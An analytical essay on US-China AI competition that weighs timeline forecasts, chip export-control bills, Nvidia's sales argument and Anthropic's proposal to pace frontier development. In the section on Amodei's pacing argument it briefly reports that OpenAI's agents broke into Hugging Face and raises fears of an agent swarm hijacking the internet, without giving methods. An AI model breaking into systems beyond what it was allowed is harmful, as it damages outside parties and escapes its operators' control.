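In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding complains about others in AI governance as well as Amodei. He has worked in the field since 2017 and says that people in it have told him throughout that AGI was two years off. He likens this to a commentator's description of a basketball prospect as "two years away from being two years away". He also jokes that Anthropic's next paper will put the deadline at 2030.

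Two forecasts are weak evidence of a trend. In January 2025, the middle of Amodei's range was the end of 2026, 23 months away. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic said it expected transformative AI by 2028. The start of that year was then about 20 months away and the end about 31, so the date had come slightly closer or moved further away, depending on how one reads "by 2028". Amodei had also allowed for a later date soon after the essay, when he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that the critical period would come in "2026, 2027, or at the latest, 2030".

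A forecaster can also honestly say for several years in a row that AI will probably reach the critical point within two years. Suppose that AI has a 30 percent chance each year of reaching it. The chance that it gets there within two years is 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent, and if nothing has happened a year later, the chance for the next two years is still 51 percent. But the chance of ten years without success is only 3 percent, so a long run of misses should persuade the forecaster that 30 percent was too high. More importantly for policy, a forecaster who thinks this way has no grounds for calling any particular year the last chance to act.

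Ding's criticism of the rhetoric is fair, but people who dismissed short timelines have not done well either. In 2024, Lawfare described Aschenbrenner's claims, including AGI as soon as 2027, as "large calls". According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it measured as over the two before. The speed-up dates from April 2024, two months before Aschenbrenner published. A sceptic who had extended the earlier trend would have expected only about half the progress that followed. Ding suggests that AI may take ten years or more to affect national power, which nobody can check until the mid-2030s.

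Fast progress makes an early date for transformative AI more plausible, but it doesn't mean China is catching up, because American and Chinese models both improved quickly in 2025.

### Warnings that may prevent what they predict

A warning can look like a false alarm if it leads to action that prevents the predicted harm. Eighteen months after the commission reported, Sullivan listed $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, easier immigration for scientists and closer screening of foreign investment. The first broad chip controls followed three weeks later. If the United States still leads in 2031, the commission's members can say that it leads because the government acted on their warning.

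We can partly test whether the warnings prevented China from catching up by comparing fields that American policy restricted with fields it left alone. In 2017, China's plan ranked the country second in the world for AI papers and patents. Export controls hardly affected either, and China now leads in both. In advanced chips, which the controls targeted directly, it remains far behind. This is what we would expect if the warnings worked. But advanced chips are also much harder to produce than papers, so China would probably have been slower there anyway.

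ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argued in 2024 that the controls had made China try harder. If so, warnings about China could help create the competition they describe.

A warning is easier to test when nobody acts on it. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities unless American developers tightened their security very soon. According to Parrack in October 2026, they have not tightened it enough to keep out a determined government. Yet Chinese models still trail by months, which is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction. It isn't conclusive, because he was writing about the algorithms for AGI, and if China had already stolen them, it might not reveal it.

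### What a new claim of two or three years is worth

Of the seven claims in the table, only Schmidt's and Heim's were forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Both could have turned out clearly wrong, and Heim's did on at least one good measure. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's claims can still turn out wrong. Sullivan's aim could never be proved wrong, and China's goal for 2025 and the commission's warning were almost as hard to disprove. ITIF's statement that it is "only a matter of time" before China matches or surpasses the United States can't be disproved either, because it gives no date.

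In 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. Forecasters often grade such predictions by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Sentinel will get 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches 160 by then and 0.53 if none does, while someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. After a few dozen such questions, a reader would know how far to trust the group. Anthropic and its critics rarely give probabilities, so no one can grade their claims this way.

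Two expired forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are slight evidence against any new claim that China is about to catch up with the US. They do not help show when transformative AI will arrive, which Anthropic's 2028 deadline mostly depends on, because earlier forecasts of its arrival cannot be scored yet.

The warnings are also too frequent to be very informative. Similar ones appeared in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. A reader might put the chance that the window will close within three years at 20 percent, and expect such warnings in 90 percent of years when that is true and 70 percent of years when it is not. A new warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to 24 percent. Any larger change has to come from the evidence offered with the warning, such as a measured rise in Chinese chip output or proof that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

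## Choosing a policy when the length of the window is unknown

Nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the US government has to choose a policy toward China without knowing how long the US advantage will matter. It has three main options.

| Choice | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten controls | The American lead in compute grows while AI matters most | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation and perhaps a stronger Huawei later |
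| Sell or rent chips under conditions | Chinese developers depend on chips that Washington can withhold | China has more compute in the meantime |
| Pace development and seek agreement with Beijing | Developers gain time to make models safe, and China slows down too | The United States loses its lead if China does not slow down |

Some politicians want to combine tighter chip controls with limits on AI development. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports such controls and told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the country must "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", according to Hendrix.

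### What the pending bills would do

Congress is close to writing tighter controls into law. Its leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three bills' main provisions.

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, targets Chinese remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
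| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allies 150 days to align their rules |

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the chip package the last approval it needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he had not signalled support before. By 9 December the Overwatch Act was in the defence bill, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that fresh criticism of Nvidia's chief executive won lawmakers over. The measures will become law only if both chambers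 pass the final text and the president signs it.

The Overwatch Act's ban would change little at first, because the terms BIS set in January already exclude Blackwell chips. It would mainly stop President Trump from offering them to Beijing as part of a deal. If the ban began in January 2027, its minimum term would end in mid-2028, the year of Anthropic's two scenarios.

The MATCH Act could matter more in the long run, but much of its cost would fall on allies. ASML expects to earn about 20 percent of its revenue in China this year. Negotiators have already softened the bill, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. During the Cold War, Western governments that jointly controlled exports to the Soviet bloc often quarrelled over the rules, even though conditions favoured cooperation more than they do now.

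Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. A year earlier, Nvidia had helped defeat a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, with White House support. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, such disputes arise because the White House assumes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still thinks that denying China technology can work.

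Tighter controls also cost American companies money. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls had reduced the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion. It adds that companies spend less on research when their market is smaller. That is a reasonable concern, but the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold to China last quarter came to about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue, too little to matter much to its research budget.

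### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive argues in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. On this view, Washington can let China buy older chips without giving up its lead. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his further argument that licensed sales preserve American influence, while a ban could give Huawei a protected market.

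The influence would come from Chinese companies' dependence on American technology. If Alibaba trains its models on Nvidia chips and software, it has less reason to spend money adapting its code to Huawei's chips. Washington could then threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. Renting out chips gives Washington a stronger hold than selling them, because a cloud company can end a customer's access in a day, while a chip in a Shanghai data centre will keep running for years whatever Washington does.

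The argument has serious weaknesses. The most obvious is that Beijing also understands dependence. It was slow to let Chinese companies buy the H200, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance regardless of American policy. Conditions on sales also need enforcement, which has been poor. Huang told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia now plans to require some foreign customers to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

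Chinese models can also win customers while depending on American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services give those models a platform to spread. Nvidia earns money whichever country's model runs on its chips, so its commercial interest can diverge from the American interest in leading at models.

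### Rhodium's four outcomes for 2030

Rhodium Group's two scenarios, renting through the big US cloud providers and strict enforcement without H200 sales, let us compare the first two choices. The table gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. The figure in brackets is the model lag that the earlier formula predicts if both countries share better methods.

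| US policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud providers | 5 to 1 (8 months) | 3 to 1 (6 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 (15 months) | 5 to 1 (8 months) |

Strict enforcement would add between six and seven months to the predicted lag if Chinese chipmaking goes poorly, but less than three months if it goes well.

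Expressing China's compute as a percentage of American compute explains the difference. If Chinese output grows slowly, China would have 20 percent as much compute as the United States under the rental policy and 6 percent under strict enforcement. If it grows quickly, China would have 33 percent and 20 percent. Strict enforcement takes away about the same amount in both cases, 13 or 14 percent of the American total, but that is a much larger share of China's compute when China makes few chips of its own.

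The same figures give a rough measure of China's dependence. If American policy did not affect China's own output, about 70 percent of the compute available to Chinese firms under the rental policy would be subject to American decisions in the slow case, and 40 percent in the fast case. Nvidia's strategy would thus give Washington the most leverage in the slow case, where strict enforcement would also gain the most, and neither policy would achieve much if Huawei succeeds.

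Critics of controls say strict enforcement would raise China's output by making it try harder. But even if strict enforcement alone turned slow growth into fast growth, the table's ratio for 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as under the rental policy with slow growth. On Rhodium Group's numbers, strict enforcement cannot leave the United States with a smaller compute lead in 2030, so the case against it has to rest on later effects, money or relations with Beijing.

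Rhodium Group uses two different baselines for 2027, which can make strict enforcement look slightly better than it is. It says that strict enforcement would double the ratio that year from 6 to 12, but it puts the ratio under the rental policy at 7, so the choice between the two policies is between 12 and 7. The baselines probably differ because Rhodium Group considers closing the back doors of smuggling and unregulated renting essential to both policies, so even the rental policy would leave China with somewhat less compute than it gets under weak enforcement.

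Rhodium Group thinks a "muddled path" is more likely than either scenario, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's technology advisers will keep Washington from committing to one policy. China would then keep building its own industry while losing less American compute than under strict enforcement, and the United States would get little of the leverage that Nvidia promises.

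### What changes if AI takes a decade

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, treats the dispute over controls as one about timelines and predictions. A simple projection shows how much these predictions matter. It starts from the slow case above, in which China's own chips give it 6 percent of American compute and American chips add another 14 percent. It assumes that under the rental policy the 14 percent stays constant while the share from Chinese chips grows by 15 percent a year. Strict enforcement removes the American chips but makes the Chinese share grow faster.

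| Years later | Rental policy | Strict, Chinese share grows 20% a year | Strict, Chinese share grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| 10 | 38% | 37% | 83% |

The entries are Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute. If transformative AI arrives within two years, strict enforcement is clearly better for the American lead, because even a strong Chinese response would not have had time to work. After ten years, which policy is better depends almost entirely on the size of that response. A modest increase in growth, from 15 to 20 percent a year, leaves the two policies about equal. An increase to 30 percent gives China more than twice as much compute as it would have had under the rental policy.

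These growth rates are invented, and there is little evidence so far that controls will help China mass-produce advanced chips sooner. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says that the controls bought time but also encouraged a Chinese industry independent of the West. Both claims could be true. The time would be very valuable to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028, but much less so to Jeffrey Ding, who expects AI to take decades to have its full effect.

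However, a long timeline favours selling chips only if controls greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking. Someone who expects a slow contest can still support strict controls if they think Beijing will pursue self-reliance at full speed anyway.

### Why Amodei links slowing down to stricter controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued since September that American companies should slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could turn the entire internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

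By pacing, Amodei does not mean an end to training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
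3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

The connection to China follows from simple arithmetic. Let the American lead be L months of progress at normal speed, and let the United States and China advance at speeds v₁ and v₂, where 1 is normal. If China is faster, it catches up after

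T = L ÷ (v₂ − v₁) months.

If the United States had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 14 months by continuing at full speed. If controls slowed China to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 28 months. If they slowed China to half speed, the lead would not shrink. Tighter controls would therefore give American companies more time to be careful. This calculation probably overstates how quickly the lead would shrink, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

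Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and to stop smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He predicted that these measures would widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he called "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important". That window would end between 2029 and 2031, later than the 2028 deadline in Anthropic's May policy paper. Parrack's argument about compute, by contrast, implies that the United States has some room to slow down even without new controls.

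In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He again wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would back a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

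### Replies from Beijing and from American critics

China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering within two days, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Stan also quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". But the commerce ministry was probably responding to American accusations about distillation. Stan's source, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reports that the ministry spoke in answer to those accusations a few days before the essay appeared.

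Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since rivals have often negotiated while competing, but trying to widen the lead does make cooperation harder to get. Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, so looser controls are among the most valuable things the United States could offer. If Amodei rules them out, he has to persuade Beijing to slow down mainly for its own safety, or in return for American restraint.

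Other Chinese experts pointed to Anthropic's interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said a company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and therefore more valuable, once people believe its technology will decide national security.

American critics have made similar points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A speed limit would tend to keep companies in their current order. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by calling for a law, though Anthropic would still strongly influence what counted as safe. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself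 U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

Lawfare rejects the argument that domestic AI rules would simply give China an advantage if it adopted none. Lawfare's objection is persuasive for audits and embedded evaluators, which would slow development only a little. It is weaker for a strict limit on the pace of development, because American companies could then lose their lead.

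Pacing also faces a legal obstacle. Companies that agree to release better models more slowly may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants government support. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators have tried to create an exemption.

### Retaliation and talks

China's strongest counter-move is to withhold rare earths. Doing so in 2025 helped it end the American licence requirement for chip-design software. The episode suggests that the United States can trade controls for concessions, but also that China can force it to abandon them.

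If the pending bills passed, Trump could not give up the controls they wrote into law, so Beijing would gain less by threatening him. He would also have less to offer in return for an agreement on AI safety.

On 16 October Beijing proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers Chinese companies' deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public. The direct harm to the United States would be small, since American developers hardly depend on secret Chinese technology. But the rules could discourage Chinese companies from running their best models in rented data centres overseas, which would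 weaken the dependence that Nvidia hopes to create.

Talks have continued despite this. Axios reported that when Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. BIS issued its rule on remote access days before Trump left for a second meeting in Shenzhen in November, and the meeting went ahead. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted "joint guardrails", without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

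The events of the autumn therefore provide some evidence that new controls do not end talks, but none that talks can produce a verifiable limit on development. A limit on training would be far more intrusive than an incident channel, which helps governments avoid misunderstandings, because each side would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

### Which beliefs favour which choice

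Much of the disagreement comes down to a few beliefs.

| Belief | Choice it favours |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will probably arrive by about 2030 | Tighter controls |
| It is a decade away, and controls greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking | Sales or rentals under conditions |
| Washington would really cut off Chinese customers in a crisis | Rentals rather than sales |
| Developers cannot make models safe at the present speed | Pacing |
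| Beijing would keep a verifiable agreement | Pacing, with controls as something to trade |
| Beijing would break any agreement | Pacing only as far as the American lead allows, with strict controls |

Nobody needs to be certain about the date to choose. Let P be the chance that transformative AI arrives soon, B the benefit of strict controls if it does, and C their cost if it does not. Strict controls are worth having if

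P × B > (1 − P) × C.

Someone who thinks B is four times as large as C should support strict controls whenever P is above 20 percent, while someone who thinks the two are equal should support them only when P is above 50 percent. So a person can doubt that AI will arrive by 2030 and still reasonably prefer strict controls, if a narrow lead at the critical moment would be very harmful.

Uncertainty also favours choices that Washington can reverse. It can end a short rental contract if AI advances faster than expected, but it cannot recall chips already sold. Controls are easier to reverse than sales, though some of their effects would remain, because Chinese programmers who had switched to Huawei's software might not switch back.

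Restricting chipmaking machines looks useful under more of these beliefs than restricting chips does. If such restrictions kept China's output growing slowly, strict enforcement could produce a lead of 17 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The rental policy would then also leave Chinese companies far more dependent on American compute, and American developers could slow down with less risk of losing their lead. Nvidia's own argument is not a reason to help Huawei make more chips. The main drawbacks would be lost sales for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers and a greater chance that Beijing would again cut off rare earths.
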